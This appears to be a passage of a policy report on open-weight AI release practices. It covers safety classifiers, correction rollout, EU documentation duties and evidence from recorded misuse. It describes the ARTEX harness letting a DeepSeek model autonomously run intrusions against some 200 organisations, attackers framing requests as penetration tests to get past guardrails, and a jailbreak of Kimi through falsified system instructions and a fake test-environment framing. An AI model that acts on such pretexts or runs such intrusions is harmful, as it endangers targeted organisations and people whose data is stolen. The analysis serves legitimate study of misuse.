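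A classifier is especially useful against accidental damage because it is separate from the main model. When the pharmacy fine-tunes its chatbot, the classifier stays as it was. Suppose the chatbot used to comply with 2% of harmful requests and now complies with 20%. If the classifier catches 80% of the harmful answers, customers will receive them in response to

0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4%

of harmful requests. The filter would have removed most of the new failures, though the result is still twice the original rate. These numbers are illustrative, and the real benefit could be smaller, since a cleverly disguised request may fool both models.

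False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter on incoming requests that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce 80 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 96% of the blocked requests will be innocent. The company may switch the filter off unless it can improve the policy or use the alarm to send people to a pharmacist.

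Cutting a classifier's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce false alarms from about 2,000 to about 200 per 100,000 harmless texts. A developer that publishes a classifier should therefore state how often it flags harmless text, preferably for several kinds of business, because medical and security firms routinely discuss alarming subjects.

Tse and colleagues cite the release of a safety classifier alongside the model weights, a technical report and benchmarks as an example of good practice. This is evidence that developers have adopted the practice, but it is unclear how many deployers run the classifiers in their products. Download counts would be a poor guide, because a company can try a classifier and then abandon it.

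More programmers would probably use the safety filter if developers made it part of the standard installation. Many programmers copy the example code in a model card and change only what they need. If that code already runs the filter, it stays on unless they remove it.

### Replacement versions

The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers who discover a fault after release stop offering the dangerous version, which slows its spread, and offer a safer one, which may make the old version obsolete sooner.

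A few users will receive the new files automatically, because software that fetches a model from Hugging Face by name usually gets the latest version. Careful companies specify an exact version to keep unexpected changes from breaking their product, so they receive the new files only if they decide to switch.

Because the pharmacy chain fine-tuned the old version, it can't simply replace its own model with the corrected file. It has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. If it started from a copy that someone else had modified, it first has to wait for that person to update theirs.

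If a correction must pass through *k* parties in turn, and each independently adopts it with probability *q*, the chance that it reaches the final product is *q*^*k*. With three parties, that chance is about 22% if *q* is 60%, and about half if *q* is 80%. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few base models, the same flaw can cause many of them to fail together.

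People usually change models to get better performance, so developers can spread a correction by including it in a version that is also faster or better at coding. Users will install that version even if they don't care about the fault. But the same habit increases risk when the better model is also more dangerous. For example, users who moved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 got a model that scored more than twice as high at writing exploits.

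If a correction mainly adds refusals, users who find it irritating can go back to the old version, which remains available from anyone who kept it. Developers could help by keeping a public list of versions and explaining each correction in enough detail for deployers to judge its importance. At present, a deployer that doesn't check the model's page may never learn that a new version exists.

### Documentation duties in the European Union

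The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026.

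Open models get a partial exemption. The first two duties do not apply if a developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory. The exemption therefore removes the duty to tell the pharmacy chain about the model's limits, which is the information it most needs. Lawmakers presumably expected open developers to publish enough voluntarily, but SemiAnalysis's count gives some reason to doubt that they do.

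The exemption ends for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well over the threshold of 10²⁵. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about 2.3 × 10²², less than a four-hundredth of the threshold.

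According to Tse and colleagues, a developer whose openly licensed model falls into this class must, under the Act's Code of Practice, evaluate the model, test it against attack, protect it against theft, and track and report serious incidents. Tracking and reporting incidents will be difficult for open-weight models, because the developer will have to rely on reports from deployers, researchers and journalists.

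Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used in the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 0.06% as much text as their original training, so on that measure even a person who deliberately restored dangerous knowledge would not take on a provider's duties. The pharmacy chain therefore avoids a great deal of paperwork, but the documents may describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one its customers use.

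### Publishing too much

Detailed documentation can also help people who want to misuse a model. A report that describes how testers got a model to plan an attack may give readers a method to copy. A test score alone can help someone choose a model, and developers tend to publicise high scores. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's results on exploit tests as an achievement in the same week that it held back the weights because of those results.

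Solaiman and colleagues describe the same conflict for tools. A simple interface lets a biologist with no programming experience use a model, but it does the same for a criminal, as apps for making sexual deepfakes have shown.

Developers have more reason to withhold information that attackers could not easily find themselves. If a model tends to follow instructions hidden in web pages, anyone with the weights can discover this in an afternoon. Publishing a warning therefore gives attackers little help, and it alerts a pharmacy chain using the model that it must check what its chatbot reads. The case for withholding is stronger for a dataset that restores a model's missing knowledge of biology, because an attacker might need months and a specialist's help to assemble it.

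For gpt-oss, OpenAI published the scores from its misuse tests but not the full training method. Outsiders could compare the model with others, but they could not check whether a better-trained version would have done more damage.

Developers could give the sensitive details of their safety tests to a few outside reviewers and publish the reviewers' conclusions. The EU's rules for systemic-risk models already separate the documents that go to regulators from those that go to other companies. In a public model card, the developer could state which dangerous task it tested, how much effort the testers made and how far the model got, and leave out the prompts and data that produced the result. A deployer choosing a chatbot rarely needs those.

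## What recorded misuse shows about the effect of release practices

Readers of a model card can learn what testers got a model to do. It is harder to find out whether a release practice reduced harm, because the answer depends on what misusers did and what they would have done if the developer had released the model differently.

### What a case has to establish

Let *H*₀ be the harm that would occur without a practice and *H*₁ the harm that occurs with it. The effect of the practice is

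*H*₀ − *H*₁.

Only one of the two happens for a given release, so researchers have to estimate the other from something comparable, such as a group of people randomly assigned to work without the model, or a similar model whose developer followed different release practices.

An incident report usually establishes that an attacker used a particular model. That alone is weak evidence that stricter release practices would have prevented the attack, because the attacker might have succeeded without the model, got round those practices, or switched to another model.

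Much of the public evidence falls well short of this standard. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a program that removes models' refusals to someone interested in scam calls. Neither anecdote shows that a crime followed, or that these people could not have got the same help from a search engine or an ordinary chatbot.

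### Which misuse comes to light

Hosts can watch for misuse, but when people run a model themselves, outsiders often learn of misuse only because somebody made a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the American security firm CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean financial companies to servers where the attacker had left files open to anyone. The files included histories of his sessions with an AI coding tool, and one prompt contained a Telegram username and a location in Guangdong. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* describes another case, in which researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a small company that sells hacking software.

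The attackers in such reports are probably more careless than average, because a careful group that runs a model on its own machines may never appear in them.

Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model and its provider detects 40% of them, while 300 people misuse a downloaded model and outsiders discover 5%. The record would contain 40 cases for the hosted model and 15 for the downloaded one. Case counts would make the hosted model look like the bigger problem, although three times as many people had misused the downloaded one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real detection rates.

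Comparing recorded misuse between developers can also mislead. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told The Straits Times that it had yet to record an incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. TeamT5 believes that the model is too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot's safety work is a less likely explanation, because government testers had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Developers who take more care may also build larger models or attract different customers, and either could reduce the misuse that investigators find.

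Trends over time have a similar weakness. According to TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time of its announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The rise may not be due to Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, because a new attack program was spreading in the same months and investigators were learning to recognise it.

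### The DeepSeek attacks in 14 countries

The best-known case involved that program, ARTEX. On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the activity began on 17 October and came from a single controller over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies.

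The number of these attacks that succeeded is uncertain. In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the group went on to operate inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA says that CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop of about 140 compromised targets, including cases in which the firm had only moderate confidence. The second figure is more than 15 times the first, so any estimate of the harm depends heavily on which one a reader accepts.

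iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* calls ARTEX a harness, meaning software that gives a language model tools. ARTEX contains no AI model itself. Its tools include a command shell for running instructions on a computer, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. In Vapor Panda's campaign, a person set the goals and stepped in at decision points, while the model chose which commands to run, read the results and tried another approach when one failed.

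The clearest change was in speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that an attacker typing by hand would usually issue up to 40 commands an hour, whereas the firm saw more than 1,500 an hour with ARTEX. The number of commands is a poor measure of damage, though, because many of the extra ones probably achieved nothing. iTnews reports that ARTEX works partly by trial and error and produces hundreds of log entries in the process.

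The attacks used familiar techniques. At one pharmaceutical firm, the agent combined a flaw in the login system with another in how software read its input, then escalated its access to an administrator's account. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory, containing authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network using another key the operator already had, which he said came from an email leak in May 2024.

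A skilled hacker with the same keys could probably have broken in without a model, though perhaps not while attacking dozens of other organisations. The model seems to have contributed mainly labour. CrowdStrike similarly concluded that one operator could pursue more targets, with a wider range of techniques, than would be feasible by hand (quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, 2026).

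The security firm Kaspersky reported roughly how long each stage took in a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, spent about a day looking around, and then showed no activity for two weeks. After they installed an AI-directed program, it secured its foothold and examined the machine within two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts within three to four days. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without AI.

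Vapor Panda's history doesn't provide that comparison either. CrowdStrike had tracked the group since 2021 and had never before seen it use AI tools. But the group adopted ARTEX and DeepSeek together, so any increase in its activity could be due to the harness, the model or both. New orders from whoever directs the group could also explain it.

A smaller case shows how much the result depends on the user and the target. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a man in Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to a different agent program. The agent searched for flaws and tried to exploit them on its own, but all three listed attempts failed because of how the targets handled logins. The man did better by hand, stealing data through one flaw and running commands through another, but he did not fully compromise any of his intended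 targets.

Speed also made the attackers easier to spot. ARTEX left its own name in files and account names, which gave defenders something simple to search for. Meyers told Korean reporters that organisations can still detect such attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. A fair estimate of what the model added would have to subtract the intrusions that failed because they were so easy to detect.

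### Whether Vapor Panda needed open weights

DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells hosted access, and accounts of the campaign do not make clear which Vapor Panda used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that the group may have cut its costs by running models in its own environment. Ding and Anderson explain that open-weight models attract hackers because they can run them locally and change their settings, but investigators have not shown that Vapor Panda did either.

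Vapor Panda probably had no need to change the model. The FBI said in an alert of 13 November that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it had analysed. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the bureau attributed this to the models' abilities, their fairly low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". An attacker who can get help by describing a break-in as an authorised test doesn't have to fine-tune away any refusals. If Vapor Panda worked this way, making DeepSeek's refusals harder to remove would have made no difference.

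Better refusals in DeepSeek's published model might have made some difference, though a group with Vapor Panda's skills could have removed them or found another pretext. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for weapons by interfering with its system instructions and convincing it that it was in a safe testing environment. The process took a week but did not require editing the weights.

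Cost may have mattered more than privacy. In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Those tokens would cost $140 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million, or $4,200 at $3 per million. For all 200 targets at the same usage, the totals would be $28,000 and $840,000. A government-backed group could perhaps afford either, but the difference would matter to a small criminal gang. Open weights can therefore help attackers who never download them, because competition among hosting companies keeps the price down.

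If Vapor Panda did use a hosted service, the provider had a chance to notice. Providers had the same chance in some earlier misuse of open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) describes LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team revealed in July 2025. LameHug sent built-in instructions, written in ordinary language, through Hugging Face's hosted service to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which turned them into commands. Although the model was open-weight, Hugging Face had the power to block the requests.

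Hosts can't always tell whom they are serving, though. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found an ARTEX campaign in which attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for searching for more. A host in that position sees a legitimate customer's account, so checking the customer's identity doesn't help.

### Whether another model would have served

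ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and any provider with an OpenAI-compatible API, so replacing DeepSeek would take little more than a change of settings. Vapor Panda already used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. The man behind the South Korean attacks used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as his main model, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and asked Claude to help him find Telegram groups where he could sell the stolen data. The hacker in Zhuhai had set up models from four other Chinese model families and tried tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

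Attackers of this kind evidently know how to switch models. In the measure (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*), their *s* is probably close to 1, and a change by DeepSeek alone would have prevented few of their attacks. But having several models set up doesn't show that all of them would have worked equally well. The FBI found a clear preference for DeepSeek, which suggests that attackers would lose money or get worse results without it.

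TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told The Straits Times that Chinese hackers want Western models too, but that these have much stricter safeguards, which take far more effort to get round. This is some of the best recorded evidence that a safeguard changed misusers' behaviour, but the hackers chose another model and went on attacking.

The South Korean case also bears on Z.ai's two-week delay. Within about a month of GLM-5.3's full release, an attacker was using it in a campaign that exposed the personal data of tens of thousands of people. The delay did not keep the model from criminals, but two weeks was too short to do that, and the attacker may have used Z.ai's cheap subscription rather than the weights. CrowdStrike also found that his copy of ARTEX ran on DeepSeek's model, so GLM-5.3 may have contributed little to the harm.

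ARTEX is a useful parallel because its developer tried to recall it, and a downloaded model is no easier to recall than a downloaded program. He published the program in July 2026 and made its page unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse. Vapor Panda began using it nine days later. By early November, researchers could find more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, and other people had published modified and commercial versions. Some of the consoles may have belonged to legitimate testers, and the withdrawal may have deterred a few newcomers, but it didn't stop the program from spreading.

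### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0

Stable Diffusion is the family of image models behind many of the deepfakes that Hawkins and colleagues studied. Two versions were released within weeks of each other, and only the later one had strict filtering. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment for open weights, meaning an event outside researchers' control that exposes similar people to different conditions.

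In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its training data was a huge collection of web images that included sexual ones, and its main safeguard was a separate checker that blanked out explicit pictures. Users could switch the checker off with a small change to the code. About five weeks later, Stability AI published version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch on filtered images. The developers had used a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was unsafe, and left out every image that scored above 0.1.

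Such a strict limit also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a limit of 0.98 that excluded only images the classifier flagged with near certainty.

Many users complained about version 2.0 and stayed with 1.5. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online services, described 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). He recommended that platforms stop distributing, where feasible, models based on 1.5 that had no added safety measures.

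Users also had reasons unrelated to the filter to stay with the older versions. Stability AI had replaced the part of the model that interprets written prompts, and the names of artists and celebrities no longer worked as well. People who wanted a painting in a particular style had reason to complain, as did people who wanted pornography. Tools and add-ons that hobbyists had already built for the older versions also did not work with the new one.

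People also chose which version to use, so a simple comparison of abuse rates can't show whether the filter in version 2.0 prevented abuse. Suppose 1,000 people want to make abusive images and 950 of them use version 1.5 because it suits their purpose. An analyst would find far more abuse among users of 1.5 and might credit the filter in 2.0 with the difference. But if 2.0 had never existed, those 950 people would still have used 1.5, and the amount of abuse would have been almost the same.

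Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal. These findings show that people misused open models on a large scale. To estimate what filtering could have prevented, researchers would also need to know which versions the offenders used and how many would have found another way to make the images.

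Later events suggest that users cared more about a model's quality than about whether its developer had filtered it. In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, which made better pictures, and many people switched to it. Some fine-tuned it extensively on sexual images. Restoring missing content is much easier here than in biology, because sexual pictures are abundant and anyone can tell whether the model has learned to make them.

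Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until their users pointed them to another copy, including one on Hugging Face itself. The removal inconvenienced software developers but hardly hindered anyone who had already saved the file. If abuse imagery had fallen afterwards, the fall would have been hard to attribute to the removal, because a stronger model, Flux, came out the same month.

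The comparison suggests that a developer has the most to gain from filtering its first capable model, because filtering a new version gives little protection while people can still get a good unfiltered one. Stability AI introduced its filter three months after the first public version of Stable Diffusion. If the first version had been filtered too, people who wanted sexual images would have had to add the content to the model themselves or wait for another developer. Some of them might have given up, though it is impossible to tell how many from what happened.

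### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing their own model. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work. They assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models available in mid-2025. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic material.

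In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

With so few successes, the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to about 6 points in favour of the group with AI. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. The result is therefore evidence against a dramatic benefit from these models, such as raising completion to 30%, but not against a modest one.

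Some of the other results hint at a modest benefit. The participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Small gains at each step can add up when a person has to complete every step. If a procedure has five independent steps and a novice has a 57% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing is

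0.57⁵ ≈ 6%.

Raising the chance of success at each step to 65% would raise the chance of finishing to about 12%. These figures are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, since a person who is careful at one step tends to be careful at the others.

The trial is most useful for putting an upper limit on the harm that release practices could have prevented, because no safeguard can prevent more harm than the model would otherwise have caused. If models from mid-2025 gave novices little help with this work, then refusal training, filtering or keeping the weights secret can't have prevented much harm from novices using those models for it. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might use a model to choose a method or diagnose a failure.

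This limit may not hold for later models, which are more capable and whose users have had more practice. How much these differences matter depends on why the novices failed. If most of them handled the equipment clumsily, a better model might still be of little use. But if they couldn't work out what had gone wrong, a model that could suggest a remedy from a photograph of a failed culture might help a great deal. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

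The null result still matters for interpreting newer test scores. Models had done well on written biology tests before the trial, but this translated into little measurable success in the laboratory. Any claim that a later model would or would not greatly help a novice should therefore be supported by evidence from practical work.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Claims about defensive use need similar scrutiny. In the best-known case, Hugging Face switched to open-weight models in July 2026 after safeguards on closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News reported that the blocked work was reverse engineering.

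In one respect this is better evidence than the DeepSeek attacks. Hugging Face had tried closed models first, so it saw part of what would have happened without open weights. Investigators of an attack rarely learn what the attacker would have done without his preferred model.

Without the open models, Hugging Face might still have managed by asking a closed provider for an exemption, hiring more analysts or doing the work more slowly by hand. But all of these take time, and intruders can move quickly. The FBI says that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. There is no public estimate of how many hours the open models saved Hugging Face, or of any damage they prevented.

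The case also supports more than one change to release practices. Developers of closed models could have avoided the problem by approving known security teams in advance, without anyone publishing weights. Open weights have an advantage for organisations that nobody would think to approve, such as a small hospital that discovers an intrusion, provided it can run a model or find a host to run one.

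The number of recorded defensive uses can't be meaningfully compared with the number of recorded attacks, because the two are not reported equally. Hugging Face distributes open models and had a strong incentive to publicize its case, whereas most companies prefer to keep quiet about break-ins, and attackers hide their work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its investigation, and the man who attacked South Korean banks used GLM-5.3, another version of the same model. Determining whether the model helped the defender or the attacker more would require estimating what each would have achieved without it.

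### Studies that could measure substitution

Security firms could improve the evidence with little extra work by recording a few more facts about each incident: the exact model and version, whether anyone had altered it, whether the attacker ran it or paid a host, which other models the attacker had ready, and which requests the model refused. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's campaign, so some of this information may already exist. Records of refusals would be especially helpful because they could show whether the attacker gave up, rephrased the request or switched models.

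A randomised trial could measure substitution directly. Researchers could recruit people with some experience of security testing, randomly assign each person to one of four groups, and give them a week to break into a simulated company network. The success rates below are illustrative.

| What participants may use | Share who break in |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools and internet search, without language models | 10% |
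| The same, plus a filtered model | 20% |
| The same, plus the filtered model and any other public model | 50% |
| The same, plus the unfiltered model and any other public model | 60% |

To isolate the effect of substitution, the researchers would need a fifth group with access to only the unfiltered model. Suppose 60% of that group also broke in. Filtering would lower the success rate by 40 percentage points (from 60% to 20%) without substitutes, but by only 10 (from 60% to 50%) with them. Substitution would cancel three-quarters of the filter's effect. A developer that tested only its own model would measure the 40-point fall and might claim a benefit four times too large.

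The researchers could repeat the trial after more developers had adopted the same filter. If the third group's success rate fell from 50% to 30%, that would show how much more effective the practice is when it is common. They should also let some participants fine-tune the filtered model or download a modified copy. Otherwise, the trial would overstate the benefit of a filter that works only when the weights are unmodified.

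Researchers would need roughly 320 participants in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the biology trial's success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Laboratory places are expensive, so measuring how far each participant gets may be more realistic than counting only the few who finish. A simulated network costs much less, so hacking is a better subject for a first study of substitution.

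Researchers could observe real attackers, rather than trial volunteers, through decoys such as the fake AI service that Symantec set up. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. If investigators could identify the models behind a reasonable share of such attacks, they could see what happened when a developer changed its release practices.

Suppose decoys record 1,000 attacks a month, of which 600 use DeepSeek models. DeepSeek then replaces its hosted models with filtered ones and publishes only filtered weights from then on. Some months later, the decoys record 900 attacks a month, of which 270 use DeepSeek models. Attacks with DeepSeek models have fallen by 330 and attacks with other models have risen by 230, so about 70% of the lost DeepSeek attacks seem to have moved to other models.

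This inference would be safe only if nothing else had changed. Researchers could compare the trend with the trend in attacks that don't use AI, and they should say in advance which result would count as success. They would also need to separate old DeepSeek versions from new ones, since attackers could keep using an unfiltered version, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The main weakness of this approach is that identifying the model can be difficult. CrowdStrike could not name the second model in Vapor Panda's campaign, and TeamT5 says it often has the same difficulty.

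Hosting platforms could study the effects of new rules as they introduce them. A platform that can't check every category of upload from the first day could choose the order at random, then count how many of the blocked models reappear on mirror sites and how often people download them there. Nobody would have to leave known abusive models online for the experiment, because the platform would still check as fast as it could and randomise only the order.

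Companies that sell access to models could compare banned users' payment details or network addresses, in a protected form, to estimate how many opened an account with another host within a month. The estimate would give a minimum value for *s* among people who had been caught, and it would miss anyone who switched to a private copy. Competitors would have to share information about customers, some of whom they had banned by mistake, so an independent body would probably have to hold the data and let banned users appeal.
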